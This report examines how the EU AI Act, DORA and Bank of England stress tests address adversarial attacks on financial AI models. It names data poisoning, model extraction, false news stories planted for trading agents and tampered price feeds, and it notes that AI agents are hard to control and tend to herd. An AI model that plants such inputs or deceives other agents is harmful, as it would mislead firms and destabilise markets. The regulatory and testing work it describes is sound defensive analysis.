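The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which could include model extraction and membership inference. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a lender can't yet tell whether a model that approves 5% of false applications would comply.

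These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in 2026, delays them until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The Act's high-risk list doesn't include trading models or models that assess companies, so the duties don't cover the price and news attacks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, covers technology failures and cyberattacks. Firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, have contracts that let them inspect important ones, and plan how to leave them. EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical, and named 19 in November 2025. These rules help with a corrupted update or a compromised credit-score vendor, but they don't give firms a second supplier, and authorities may never name a small company as critical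 even if many firms use its code.

DORA, the Market Abuse Regulation and the SEC's market access rule don't explicitly mention adversarial attacks on models, but some attacks still fall under DORA. An intruder who alters a firm's price feed has compromised its systems, so the firm may have to report it. DORA's reporting duty probably doesn't apply when someone posts a false story for trading agents to read, because nobody has broken into a system and every computer has worked as designed.

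### Shared reports and system-wide tests

Reporting attacks lets one firm's discovery protect others. If an attack hits 20 firms and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But this helps the others only if a firm that notices reports the attack quickly and someone passes on the warning. DORA requires a first report within four hours of a firm deciding that an incident is major, and at most 24 hours after the firm learns of it. But a small, steady distortion of a fund's forecasts would probably never count as major.

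Reports are also limited to what firms notice and are willing to share. Public databases contain even less. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, lists the Bank's concerns about trading agents as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred (*Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, 2026). The FSB has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, including incident management, according to Business Quarter. In June 2026, G7 leaders asked their cyber experts to improve information sharing as appropriate, as Breeden notes. A useful report of a model attack would need to include the false input so that other firms could test their models on it, but firms may hesitate to share anything that reveals how their models work.

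System-wide tests can study attacks that nobody has carried out. The Bank has run exercises in which financial firms say how they would react to a shock, learn what the others plan to do, and then respond again. This can expose a plan that works for one firm but not for all of them at once, such as selling the same bonds to the same buyers. The Bank is also running Project Logos with the German central bank and an innovation unit of the Bank for International Settlements. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to see which features make them herd.

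A committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected this and pointed to its testing of AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In its latest *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single AI agents and groups of them.

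The published descriptions of these tests cover agents that react alike to the same information, but not an attacker who chooses that information to mislead them. Adding an attacker would be fairly simple. The testers could give the agents a false report, let some firms detect it and share a warning, and measure how much selling takes place before the others respond. They could then repeat the test with different order limits, trading halts and off-switches. The test would depend on invented assumptions about the agents and their buyers, which real incident reports could help correct.
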